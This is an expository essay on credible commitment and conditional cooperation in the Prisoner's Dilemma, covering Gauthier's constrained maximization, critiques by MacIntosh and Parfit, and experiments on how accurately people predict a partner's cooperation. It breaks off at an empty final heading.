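# Credible signalling of decision procedures and the circularity of conditional cooperation

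## What would it take to rely on another agent's conditional promise?

In conditional cooperation, each of two agents does its part provided that the other does too. Trade, truces and shared chores work this way. Courts, reputations and the hope of future dealings usually sustain such arrangements. Philosophers and game theorists want to know how much cooperation is possible without them, when two agents meet once, choose separately and cannot punish each other afterwards. The agents can still tell each other "I will cooperate if you will", but it is not obvious that this sentence, or anything behind it, gives either of them a reason to cooperate.

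The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational agent would turn itself into a "constrained maximizer", which cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and otherwise does whatever is best for itself. Computer scientists and economists reached a related idea by studying games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of research back to Moshe Tennenholtz's work of 2004. Researchers in both fields often study the same small game.

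### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the prisoner's dilemma at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners under interrogation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also gives a more everyday version. Bill's cap is blue and Rose's is red, and each likes the other's colour better. Each must hand over the cap or keep it without first seeing the other's decision. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. Each gets 2 if both hand over their caps and 1 if both keep them. If Rose hands hers over and Bill keeps his, Bill has two caps worth 3 to him and Rose has nothing.

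Handing over the cap is cooperation and keeping it is defection. Bill's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose cooperates, Bill gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If she defects, he gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for him in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. Bill can work this out from his own payoffs, without knowing anything about Rose's character or tastes. Rose can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

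A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only one here, because switching from cooperation to defection raises a player's payoff from 2 to 3 if the other player cooperates and from 0 to 1 if the other defects.

The argument does not require Bill and Rose to be selfish, because the payoffs can stand for any goals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a group whose members each pursue their goals rationally may all do worse than if they had not. Talking first does not seem to help either. Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers two players who agree to cooperate. The agreement does not change the payoffs, so each player still does better by defecting, and rational players who foresee this have no reason to make the agreement.

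Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the standard game, so rational players will not reach it. Some critics, including the economists Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, conclude that there is no problem to solve. But a conditional promise tries to get around one of the game's assumptions. MacIntosh (1989) states this assumption in *Two Gauthiers?* as the logical and causal independence of each person's choice from the other's.

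A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let *p* be the chance that Rose cooperates if Bill cooperates, and *q* the chance that she cooperates if he defects. Cooperating then brings Bill 2*p* on average. Defecting brings him 3*q* + (1 − *q*), which is 1 + 2*q*. So cooperation pays better exactly when

*p* − *q* > ½.

If Rose's choice takes no account of Bill's, *p* and *q* are equal, the difference is zero, and defection wins. This is the dominance argument over again. It wins even if Bill is certain that Rose will cooperate, since he then compares 3 with 2. Bill can have reason to cooperate only if Rose is a good deal more likely to cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector. (Decision theorists disagree about how to read the "if" in these two chances, and in particular about whether Bill's choice must cause Rose's for the difference to count.)

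*Assurance* is sufficient reason to expect that the other will cooperate if one does one's part, which in the formula means a high *p*. Assurance is enough in some games, such as one Macintosh discusses that the economist Amartya Sen called the Assurance Game. In it, each player likes mutual cooperation best and lone defection second best. If the 3 and the 2 in Bill's payoffs are swapped, he will gladly cooperate once he is confident that Rose will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma he also needs *q* to be low, so that he would lose her cooperation by defecting. A conditional promise meets this need if he can rely on it.

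### What one agent can see of another

A *decision procedure* is the rule, disposition or program an agent uses to decide what to do, given what it knows. "Always keep the cap" and "hand the cap to anyone who would hand over theirs" are both decision procedures. Philosophers usually speak of dispositions, meaning settled tendencies to choose in a certain way, while computer scientists speak of programs. Duclaux and colleagues use "program" broadly enough to include company bylaws, government constitutions and the weights of a trained AI model. Unlike a choice, a decision procedure exists before the agent acts, so someone else may be able to inspect it in time to use what they find.

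Agents can read one another's decision procedures to varying degrees. An agent is *transparent* if others can read its decision procedure with certainty, *translucent* if they can read it better than chance but fallibly, and *opaque* if they cannot read it at all. The first two terms come from Gauthier. Ripstein (1989) notes in *Gauthier's Liberal Individual* that Gauthier called his agents translucent because others can ascertain their dispositions reliably but not infallibly. This seems a fair description of people, who are not fully transparent but often predict one another correctly. Firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, since they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

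Duclaux and colleagues formalize the same idea. Each player submits a program from a fixed list. A *transparency map* assigns each program a belief, which is a probability distribution over the list, and the other player's program receives this belief as input. For example, the list might contain three programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one that cooperates conditionally. Under full transparency, the belief assigned to each program identifies that program with certainty. Under no transparency, all three programs are assigned the same belief, so the input doesn't reveal which one was submitted. An intermediate map might identify the unconditional defector but not distinguish between the other two.

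At the opaque end, submitting a program amounts to choosing an act in the original game. The program can contain any conditions, but it gets the same input whatever the opponent submits, so it always does the same thing. Then *p* equals *q*, and defection dominates again. Some visibility is therefore necessary for a player's act to depend on the opponent's decision procedure, but it is not sufficient.

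### Three demands on a conditional promise

Suppose Bill says to Rose, "I will give you my cap if you give me yours." For Rose to rely on this, she must be able to tell from what she observes of Bill that his choice really does depend on hers in this way. Bill must also keep to these terms after she has relied on him, and the terms must determine what the two of them will do.

Rose cannot tell from Bill's promise alone whether he will keep it, because a Bill who intends to leave with both caps would make the same promise. She needs to see his decision procedure itself, or some sign of it that a defector would find hard to fake. Ripstein doubts that Gauthier's agents can count on such a sign. Gauthier holds that one cannot read an agent's preferences directly from its behaviour, so Ripstein finds it baffling that public behaviour should still be a reliable guide to motive, especially when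 the agent stands to gain by disguise.

Even a correct reading of another agent may later become wrong. David Hume described two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and another whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Each needs the other's help, and neither has any kindness for the other. With the payoffs of the running example, if the second farmer helps today, then tomorrow the first will choose between returning the help, for 2, and staying at home, for 3, so he will stay at home. The second farmer foresees this and expects 0 from helping and 1 from not helping, so he does not help, and both lose their harvests.

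A promise to do tomorrow whatever the neighbour does today would solve this problem if the farmer were sure to keep it. Helping would then bring the neighbour 2 and refusing would bring 1. But by the time the farmer has to keep the promise, the neighbour has already acted. MacIntosh therefore divides the Prisoner's Dilemma into two problems: whether it is rational to give a credible guarantee that one will reciprocate, and whether it is rational to act on the guarantee afterwards. The second, the *compliance problem*, affects the first, because a disposition that everyone knows to be revocable gives no assurance, as MacIntosh had argued two years earlier. Rose may see with perfect accuracy that Bill now intends to hand over his cap and still have no idea what he will intend in five minutes.

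Even if Bill and Rose are completely open and always keep their word, their conditional promises may not settle what they do. Suppose each promises to do whatever the other does. They keep their promises if both hand over their caps, but also if both keep their caps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about two players who each adopt the strategy of imitating the other, since nothing in their strategies selects between the two outcomes. If Bill instead promises to match Rose while Rose promises to do the opposite of Bill, no outcome satisfies both promises. The philosopher Richmond Campbell used the term *circularity problem* for the case where each agent's cooperation depends on the other cooperating first, so neither ever starts.

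### Direct and indirect linkage

How serious the circle is depends partly on what the condition in a conditional promise refers to. In *direct linkage*, one agent's act depends on the other's act, as observed or predicted. A woman selling her car uses direct linkage when she signs over the title once she sees the buyer's money in her account. In *indirect linkage*, one agent's act depends on something that fixes or indicates the other's act. A baker uses indirect linkage when he gives a customer bread on credit because he knows she pays her debts. He acts before she does, relying on her character.

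The seller and the baker may both be making predictions, but their conditions differ. If the seller signs early because she expects the money by noon, her condition is still "if he pays", which depends directly on what he does. The baker's condition is "if she is that sort of person", which depends on character. A condition like the baker's could instead depend on an agent's preferences, the text of its program, a proof about what the program will do, a simulation of it, or its likeness to oneself.

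Each kind of link has a weakness. Observing the other's act is very safe for the observer, but only one of two parties can go second. When Bill and Rose choose at the same time, a direct link has to rely on prediction, and if each one's act depends on a prediction of the other's, the circularity returns. An indirect link can start from something already in place before anyone acts, but it is only as strong as the connection between the indicator and the act. The baker's customer, for example, may have lost her job or become less scrupulous.

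Macintosh draws this contrast when he lets cooperation depend on the other agent's "basis for action" and not on its actions. His agents know each other's preferences and know each other to be rational, but they may have to act in secret. He proposes that each agent revise its preferences so that it wants to cooperate with agents of a suitably similar kind. Rose's preferences then give Bill a reason to cooperate before he learns what she does. Macintosh takes this to leave the two acts independent, as the Prisoner's Dilemma requires, because Rose's choice is influenced by Bill's basis for choosing, which she could see beforehand, and not by his choice. Relying on bases instead of acts does not automatically prevent circularity. If each agent acquires its disposition to cooperate only on condition that the other already has one, neither can be the first to acquire it. Macintosh acknowledges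 this problem and requires that the preferences he is looking for avoid it.

Relying on another agent's conditional promise raises two questions. The first is whether an agent can show others how it decides, in a way they can read and can count on when the time comes. The second is whether "I will cooperate if you will" determines what two agents do, once both mean it and know that they both mean it. The answer can be yes to one and no to the other. Hume's farmers have no difficulty with the second question because they act in turn. If the one who needs help today promises to return it tomorrow, his neighbour's choice today settles both acts, provided that the promise holds. But the farmers have no reason to believe that it will. Computer programs can have the opposite problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two programs that can read and run each other, each written to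 work out its opponent's move and then make the opposite one. Each can read the other's full text, and neither can depart from its own, but depending on how they are written, they may loop forever without making a move.

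## Will an agent act on its disposition once the other has relied on it?

Hume tells the story of the two farmers in his *Treatise of Human Nature*, where he discusses the obligation of promises. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) retells it with details that rule out the easy solutions. Bill's crops ripen next week, and his neighbour Rose's ripen a week later. Bill is selling his farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida, where he is unlikely to meet anyone from the district again. He neither likes nor dislikes Rose. So if she helps him, neither reputation nor affection gives him a reason to help her in return.

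Because the farmers act in turn, there is no circle here, and Bill can choose among four plans for responding to Rose. The table shows how each would turn out if Rose knew for certain that he would stick to it:

| Bill's plan | Rose gets by helping | Rose gets by not helping | Rose's choice | Bill gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help whatever she does | 2 | 3 | Not help | 0 |
| Never help | 0 | 1 | Not help | 1 |
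| Do as she did | 2 | 1 | Help | 2 |
| Do the opposite | 0 | 3 | Not help | 0 |

Bill's best plan is to do whatever Rose did, and it is the only plan that gets her to help him. But once she has moved, he does better by staying at home, whatever she did. She therefore expects him never to help, so she doesn't help either, and each gets 1.

Bill has promised to do as Rose does, and he can see her choice before he makes his own, but this helps only him. Rose has to choose a week before Bill acts, so she needs some reason to believe that he will still match her choice when his turn comes.

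### From a disposition to an act

Gauthier's answer in *Morals by Agreement* was that a rational Bill would return the help, even though staying at home would bring him more. Macintosh sets out the argument for a sequential game much like this one. Adapted to the farmers, it has three steps:

1. It pays Bill to adopt the constrained maximizer's disposition. If Rose can read him, she will help him if he has it and refuse if he does not, so it brings him 2 instead of 1. Adopting it is therefore rational.
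2. An act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it pays to have.
3. So once Rose has helped, it is rational for Bill to help her.

The first step assumes that Rose can read Bill well enough, and Gauthier worked out a formula for how accurate she must be. Most of the dispute concerns the second step. On the classical view, an act is rational if it benefits the agent most, and an intention is rational only if it is an intention to do such an act. Since Bill will benefit more by staying at home, he cannot rationally intend to help. Gauthier instead asks first whether having the intention benefits the agent, and if it does, he counts the act as rational too.

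His reason is that a theory of rationality should not leave people who follow it worse off by their own standards. Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, distinguishes *parametric* choice, in which the agent treats its surroundings as fixed, from *strategic* choice, in which others adapt their choices to the agent's. A shopper facing posted prices can simply maximize, but Bill cannot, because Rose responds to how he makes decisions. In strategic choice, egoists may end up further from their goals than some non-egoists.

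A farmer with a conscience or a talent for lying would do better than Bill, who has neither. Gauthier rejects the reply that Bill is still doing as well as a rational person can, because being rational doesn't limit what Bill is able to do. Someone without a talent for lying cannot lie well, but a rational person can do things that reason doesn't recommend. Bill is able to help Rose, and his reasons are supposed to guide his choice among the things he is able to do, so it would be odd if following them correctly made him lose the harvest.

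### After Rose has helped

MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, objects that Bill does not keep benefiting from this disposition. It can bring him Rose's help before she decides, but once she has helped, its only effect is to make him take 2 when he could have 3. He would then do better to be a straightforward maximizer, and by Gauthier's own second step it is rational for him to act as one. So Bill should stay at home. If Rose is informed, she foresees this and never helps.

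The objection applies whether or not Bill sees what Rose did, because it depends on Rose no longer being able to respond. In Macintosh's version of the game, the agent who chooses last may or may not know how the other chose.

MacIntosh tries several repairs on Gauthier's behalf. One repair counts a disposition as rational if it is best overall, not just at the moment. But for an agent making a decision, "overall" means from now on, and what is best from now on changes once Rose has helped. Another requires Bill to honour any commitment he had to make to gain an earlier advantage. But after Rose has helped, he can commit himself to staying at home, which secures the further advantage of 3. The same principle then supports two conflicting commitments. MacIntosh thinks the later one should win because it takes account of Bill's new situation.

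MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, calls this the *reversion problem*. He reports that Gauthier, in correspondence, once suggested replying that an agent whose commitments reverted like this would not be deliberating in the most advantageous way, since others would know that its commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but doubts that Bill can deliberate any better while Bill's aims remain the same.

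### A disposition that Bill cannot drop

The most direct reply is to make the disposition irrevocable. Richmond Campbell argued that a constrained maximizer's disposition must be a kind of stable reflex. MacIntosh lists possible forms, including hard-wired psychological traits, compulsions induced by hypnosis, strong habits and dead man's switches. Such a mechanism makes Bill return Rose's help whether or not he still wants to. Rose can rely on it if she knows it will last until her crops are in.

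MacIntosh accepts that both farmers would then get their help, but denies that Bill would be acting rationally or freely in giving his. The standard that recommended installing the mechanism would recommend removing it as soon as Rose had helped, and Bill keeps it only because he has no choice. In *Preference's Progress* MacIntosh considers the reply that nobody is irrational for failing to do the impossible. He calls this a good question, but answers that Gauthier's principle, as it stands, requires the impossible in this case.

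This is a serious problem for Gauthier, who wanted to show that people can keep their agreements freely and rationally, but much less of one for Rose. She needs to know that the mechanism exists, what triggers it, and that Bill cannot disable it in time. She does not need to know his reasons, or whether he has any.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit discusses a signal of this kind in an example he calls Schelling's Case. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he unlocks his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. The robber sees him take it and knows what it does, so he realizes that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational. If acts are rational whenever they express an advantageous disposition, burning the manuscripts was rational too,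 which Parfit finds very hard to believe. Gauthier had replied that the man's crazy behaviour was useful because it convinced the robber, so Parfit has the robber watch him take the drug, which means the behaviour serves no purpose.

Parfit concludes that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it. He also tests Gauthier's view with a case about threats, in which two people on a desert island can each read the other's dispositions. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, so he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that one had good reason to acquire, the threat-ignorer should refuse to give up the coconut, even though he will die.

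Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion. He later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made its life go better. This lets the threat-ignorer hand over the coconut, since he can see that his disposition has turned out badly. Parfit responds with a version of the case in which the disposition saved the man's life some time ago, so acquiring it was worthwhile on the whole. The revised principle again implies that he should let himself be blown up.

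Gauthier could escape this problem by asking only whether having the disposition benefits the agent now. But then, Parfit argues, he can no longer show that it is rational to keep promises. Trustworthiness helps people while they are negotiating agreements, but it may be a burden when they have to keep them. It can still help someone who is negotiating a new agreement while keeping an old one, but Bill, on his way to Florida, is not doing that. Parfit starts from threats and reaches much the same objection as MacIntosh.

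On Parfit's view, Rose need not distrust Bill, because he may be certain to return her help even if doing so is irrational. But if Bill is rational and knows it, he may be unable to form an intention that he thinks it would be irrational to carry out. Gauthier made this claim about the intention to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Parfit thinks it is sometimes true, and that an agent might then need hypnosis or drugs, or might benefit from coming to believe that the act is rational. But the benefit would not make the belief true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie, the belief would still be false.

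### Resolutions and plans

The philosopher Edward McClennen tried to show that an agent can carry out an earlier resolve freely and for good reason. He called this *resolute choice*. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* explains that, in his view, the agent's earlier self makes the resolve and its later self has to keep it. Their preferences conflict, but the later self is not completely independent of the earlier one, and it has an incentive to keep the resolve when resolute choice gives the best result for the two together. The book's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* adds that the agent must be able to defend the plan both when making it and when acting on it, on the grounds that planning saves resources the agent values at both times.

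Suppose Bill could not rely on his own resolve and had to leave a deposit with a lawyer before Rose would help. The lawyer's fee would leave him poorer both before and after the harvest. Being resolute would save him the fee. But by the second harvest he has already saved it, and he keeps the money whether or not he helps Rose. He has a reason to help only if he still judges the plan as a whole. So Rose has to see both that Bill is firmly resolved and that he will still judge the whole plan when only its last step remains.

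Gauthier's 1994 paper defends this way of judging. Gauthier assumes that Bill is a poor deceiver and Rose a good judge of sincerity, so that only a sincere assurance will get Bill her help. Bill might sincerely assure Rose and later let her down, which would bring him 3. But he cannot choose that course as a whole, because to assure her sincerely he must intend to keep his word. The best course he can choose as a whole is to assure her and then help her, which brings him 2.

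To turn this into a test, Gauthier calls an act *intentionally compatible* with an agent's earlier acts if the agent could have done each earlier act intentionally while intending to do the later one. Someone can buy a ticket to Boston while intending to stay at home, so staying at home is compatible with having bought the ticket. But staying at home on Rose's harvest day is not compatible with having sincerely assured her of help.

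But Bill should not have to keep every foolish assurance. So Gauthier has him compare how well his life will go if he sticks to acts compatible with his assurance and how well it would have gone if he had never given any such assurance. If the first is at least as good, he sticks to those acts. Otherwise he does whatever is best for him now. In the running example Bill compares 2 with 1, so he helps, although staying at home would bring him 3. A buyer who offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50 should also pay, if it is worth $100 to him. If people knew that he reneged on offers he came to regard as too generous, they would be foolish to deal with him.

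Gauthier applies the test to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A wealthy scholar will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes you then intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at reading intentions, and what you do in the morning makes no difference to the payment. Kavka thought it could not be rational to drink, but Gauthier thinks it is. He points out that people would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to deliver the toxin at eight, if this would convince the scholar. Deciding to drink is an easier way to get the same money.

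This seems to show only that it is worth being committed to drinking the toxin. Someone who has merely made up his mind still has a choice in the morning, unlike someone lying on the couch. Levy argues in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that Gauthier fails to show that a rational intention makes the intended act rational. Gauthier would answer that anyone who separates the rationality of the intention from that of the act has to get around his own rationality to win the million, and that this is a defect in that person's theory of rationality.

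The 1994 test gives different results for threats and assurances. A threat, as Gauthier uses the word here, commits the agent to something that will hurt the agent too if the threat fails. Carrying out a failed threat would usually leave the agent worse off than if it had never made the threat, so a rational agent would not carry it out and could not sincerely make it. Gauthier therefore withdrew his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence. He still allows threats as part of a general policy that leaves the agent better off on the whole, but not a threat whose failure would bring utter disaster on the agent.

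The test also rules out some useful assurances. In Gauthier's version of the harvest with other payoffs, mutual help has a 0.8 chance of being worth 8 to Bill and a 0.2 chance of being worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5 to him. Mutual help is worth 6.4 to him on average, so assuring Rose looks worthwhile. But if it turns out to be worth nothing, helping her will leave him worse off than if he had given no assurance, so by the test he will not help. Rose gets 10 if they help each other, 9 if neither helps, and 0 if she helps and he does not. Relying on Bill would bring her 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, less than 9, so she refuses. Gauthier's remedy is again a general policy, here of giving and keeping assurances, but it works only if its other benefits outweigh the loss from keeping this one.

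Gauthier's account assures Rose only if she sees that Bill is sincere and that he deliberates by this test. She must also know that keeping his word will still leave him better off than if he had never given it. That last condition depends partly on the weather, so without a suitable policy behind his promise, even a sincere Bill might break it after a hailstorm.

MacIntosh thinks the reversion problem defeats this theory too. Once Rose has helped, Bill can form a new intention to stay at home, and acting on it will leave him better off. The requirement of intentional compatibility is meant to exclude this. But Bill accepted the requirement because it served his desires, which have not changed, and dropping it would now serve them better. Gauthier would reply that an agent who keeps this option open cannot give a sincere assurance in the first place. That seems right, but MacIntosh concludes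 the same about any agent whose desires stay the same.

### Changing what Bill wants

MacIntosh's own solution is for Bill to change his desires. In *Preference's Progress* he treats the dilemma as a game with two steps. First, Bill chooses the preferences that it would benefit him to have, judged by his current ones. Then he does whatever best satisfies the new preferences. If he comes to want to return help to a suitable partner, he will get Rose's help, so the change is worthwhile by his original preferences. When his turn comes, he helps her because he wants to.

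Suppose, for instance, that Bill comes to dislike breaking his word so much that this takes 2 off the value of staying at home after Rose has helped. Staying at home is now worth 1 to him and helping is worth 2. The classical rule that one should maximize on one's present preferences then supports him at both steps, and he never has to act against what he wants. (The exact preferences must also avoid the circularity problem.)

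This also deals with the reversion problem. Bill would do worse by his new preferences if he went back to the old ones and stayed at home. MacIntosh allows that Bill may change again for other reasons, for example if he discovers that his commitment could never have influenced Rose, or if he meets a new situation in which a further change would best serve his new preferences. But the fact that Rose has already acted does not by itself give him a reason to change back.

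Some philosophers would say that giving up an aim in order to serve it is a kind of bad faith. MacIntosh answers that forbidding such changes leads to contradictory advice. A theory on which agents should do whatever advances their desires implies that they must sometimes have themselves brainwashed into useful intentions. If those intentions also count as irrational under the theory, it implies that agents should avoid the brainwashing. Another objection is that Bill's help is no longer moral restraint if he simply wants to help. MacIntosh replies that Bill still acts against the interests he started with, and that he now helps because helping is right.

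It is less clear that Bill can change his preferences. The argument gives him a reason to want different ones, but people cannot always acquire a preference just because it would be useful. If he does, Rose can rely on him without accepting any unusual theory of rationality. She only needs to know what his preferences are and that he acts rationally on them. Knowing what he wants on the day she helps him is not enough, since she is relying on what he will want a week later. MacIntosh accordingly makes each agent's choice depend on the other's "present and foreseeable basis" for choosing. Rose has to learn Bill's basis for choosing before her own harvest, and until then he may behave the same way whether he has changed or is only pretending.

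## How accurately can people read one another's intentions, and how accurate must they be?

Rose has to decide whether to help Bill a week before he can show her what he is really like. She can go by his manner, his past and what he tells her, and she may be wrong. Gauthier accepts in *The Incompleat Egoist* that a conditional cooperator may fail to recognize a willing partner, or may trust an egoist who then takes advantage of her. So whether her disposition benefits her in practice depends on how well people read one another and on how many cooperators there are to meet. Gauthier calls this an empirical matter. His comparison of constrained and straightforward maximizers in *Morals by Agreement* gives a formula for when the disposition is beneficial, and psychologists and economists have since measured how accurately people read intentions.

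### Gauthier's condition

Imagine a population in which everyone is either a constrained or a straightforward maximizer. People meet in random pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, choosing at the same time. Straightforward maximizers always defect. Constrained maximizers cooperate only with people they take to be constrained too. (Assume for now that they keep to this disposition.) Three numbers describe the situation:

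- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and cooperate. Otherwise both defect.
- *q* is the chance that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained one, because she mistakes him for a cooperator. Otherwise both defect.

These letters describe meetings between two kinds of agent. They do not stand for the chances that Rose cooperates given each of Bill's acts.

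When a constrained maximizer meets another, she gets 2 with chance *p* and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + *p*. When she meets a straightforward maximizer, she gets 0 with chance *q* and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 − *q*. Over all her meetings she can expect

*r*(1 + *p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*).

A straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained one gets 3 with chance *q* and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2*q* on average. He gets 1 from his own kind. Over all his meetings he can expect

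*r*(1 + 2*q*) + (1 − *r*).

Subtracting the second sum from the first leaves *rp* − (1 + *r*)*q*. Constraint therefore pays exactly when

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed | If *p* is 0.9, *q* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.08 |

This agrees with what Gauthier says in the lecture. In his ideal case the cooperator always spots an egoist, so *q* is zero. She then never does worse than an egoist would, and she does better whenever she meets another cooperator. Once *q* is above zero, her prospects depend on both her skill at spotting egoists and how many of the people she meets are cooperators. Cooperators have to be better judges of character when they are rare, because they meet more people who might exploit them and fewer who would cooperate with them.

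Caution also makes the condition easier to meet. Suppose half the population is constrained, so that the ratio must exceed 3. Trusting people who recognize each other 90% of the time but mistake 40% of egoists for constrained people have a ratio of 2.25, and they would do better as egoists. Wary people who recognize each other only 30% of the time but mistake 5% of egoists for constrained people have a ratio of 6, so they do better constrained than as egoists, although they miss most of their chances to cooperate.

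### What the formula assumes about the players

Gauthier argued in an earlier paper that the constrained maximizer does better because she has some chance of making and keeping an agreement, whereas the straightforward maximizer has none. Heath (1996), in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, points out that some chance is not enough, because the constrained maximizer's gains from cooperation must outweigh her losses from being fooled. In Heath's simplified version, which leaves out the share of cooperators, the chance of detection times the value of cooperation must exceed the value of mutual defection. With the running payoffs, detection must succeed more than half the time.

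Heath also argues that Gauthier needs the players' skill at detecting one another's dispositions to be *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows of it, and so on. Suppose Bill and Rose are both constrained, and each correctly recognizes this about the other. Rose will still cooperate only if she expects Bill to. If she wrongly thinks he is a poor judge of character, she will expect him to take her for an egoist and defect, so she will defect too. If Bill suspects that she thinks this, he has to defect even if he is an excellent judge of character. Heath therefore treats the situation as a game of incomplete information, in which players act on their beliefs about what sort of player they face.

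Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, discusses limits on the values of *p* and *q* and adds the possibility of accidental exploitation, which could happen, for example, if Bill recognizes Rose and cooperates while she misjudges him and defects. But Franssen's main objection concerns *r*. In his view, the argument for constraint fits a single rational actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, but not two rational actors who are both choosing their dispositions.

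A numerical example helps here. Let *p* be 0.8 and *q* be 0.2, and let Bill and Rose each choose a disposition before they meet. Their average payoffs are:

| | Rose constrained | Rose straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill constrained** | 1.8, 1.8 | 0.8, 1.4 |
| **Bill straightforward** | 1.4, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

Bill should choose the same disposition as Rose. If she will be constrained, his payoff is 1.8 from being constrained and 1.4 from being straightforward; if she will be straightforward, these payoffs are 0.8 and 1. Choosing dispositions therefore turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into an Assurance Game with two equilibria. Bill should become constrained only if he thinks the chance that Rose will do so is above one third. A newcomer to an established population could estimate this chance by observing its members, but two people who are both still deciding have nothing yet to estimate. Franssen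 concludes that both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

Gauthier set out to explain strategic choice, so it is awkward that his formula treats other people's dispositions as fixed. A person can still use it to work out whether constraint would benefit them in a given society, and the answer depends on how well people there read one another.

### Experiments on predicting a partner's choice

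To measure how accurately people read one another's intentions, an experiment must give them a reason to deceive. If players know that a Prisoner's Dilemma is coming, a would-be defector gains by seeming cooperative, and the partner gains by detecting the pretence. Frank, Gilovich and Regan published the classic experiment of this kind in 1993. Students who had not met before talked in groups of three for 30 minutes and could make non-binding promises about the game. Each then played with the other two and predicted their choices. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0 dollars, as in the running example. The students' predictions were better than chance.

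Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with two earlier replications and three new experiments of their own at the University of Guelph. They measured accuracy by an *odds ratio*, which is the odds that players predict cooperation when their partner is a cooperator, divided by the odds that they predict it when their partner is a defector. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are no better than chance, and a ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high for cooperators.

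| Experiment | Players | Predictions | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) | 99 | 198 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | Above chance |
| Brosig (2002) | 143 | 394 | 10 minutes, pairs | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012) | 158 | 158 | 10 minutes, pairs | Above chance |
| Guelph 1 | 60 | 168 | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
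| Guelph 2 | 84 | 167 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Guelph 3 | 158 | 283 | 10 to 20 minutes, groups of 2 or 3 | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |
| All six combined | 702 | 1,368 | | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) |

The results vary much more than sampling error would explain. The first Guelph experiment found no ability to read intentions. It also had the largest groups, and Sparks and colleagues tentatively suggest that its players learned less about each partner. The third Guelph experiment found the highest accuracy of the three, but its players were going to learn one another's decisions, so they had more reason to think about their reputations. Excluding the third experiment lowers the combined odds ratio to 1.99.

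People seem to predict each other's choices less accurately when they don't expect a game. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, recruited 105 students for ten-minute conversations in groups of three. The students learned only afterwards that they would play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the others, for $9, $6, $3 or nothing. They cooperated in 66% of their decisions. Of their 206 guesses about how their partners had treated them, 109 were correct, and chance alone would have produced about 108. They would have guessed right more often by assuming that everyone cooperated.

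One likely reason is that the players expected others to choose as they had. They made their own choices before guessing, and 87% of their guesses matched the choice they had just made toward the same person. Manson and colleagues also showed videos of the conversations to outsiders, who did no better than chance if they knew they would have to guess the choices. The outsiders who did not know this guessed correctly 228 times out of 409, slightly more than the 210 expected by chance, though the difference could still be luck.

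Larger stakes do not seem to make intentions much easier to read. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2012), subjects watched players in a televised Prisoner's Dilemma and estimated the chance that each would cooperate. Their estimates were 7 percentage points higher for cooperators than for defectors. Subjects rightly expected more cooperation from women and from players who volunteered a promise. They could also tell whether players were lying when the host asked about their intentions.

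### Is this accurate enough?

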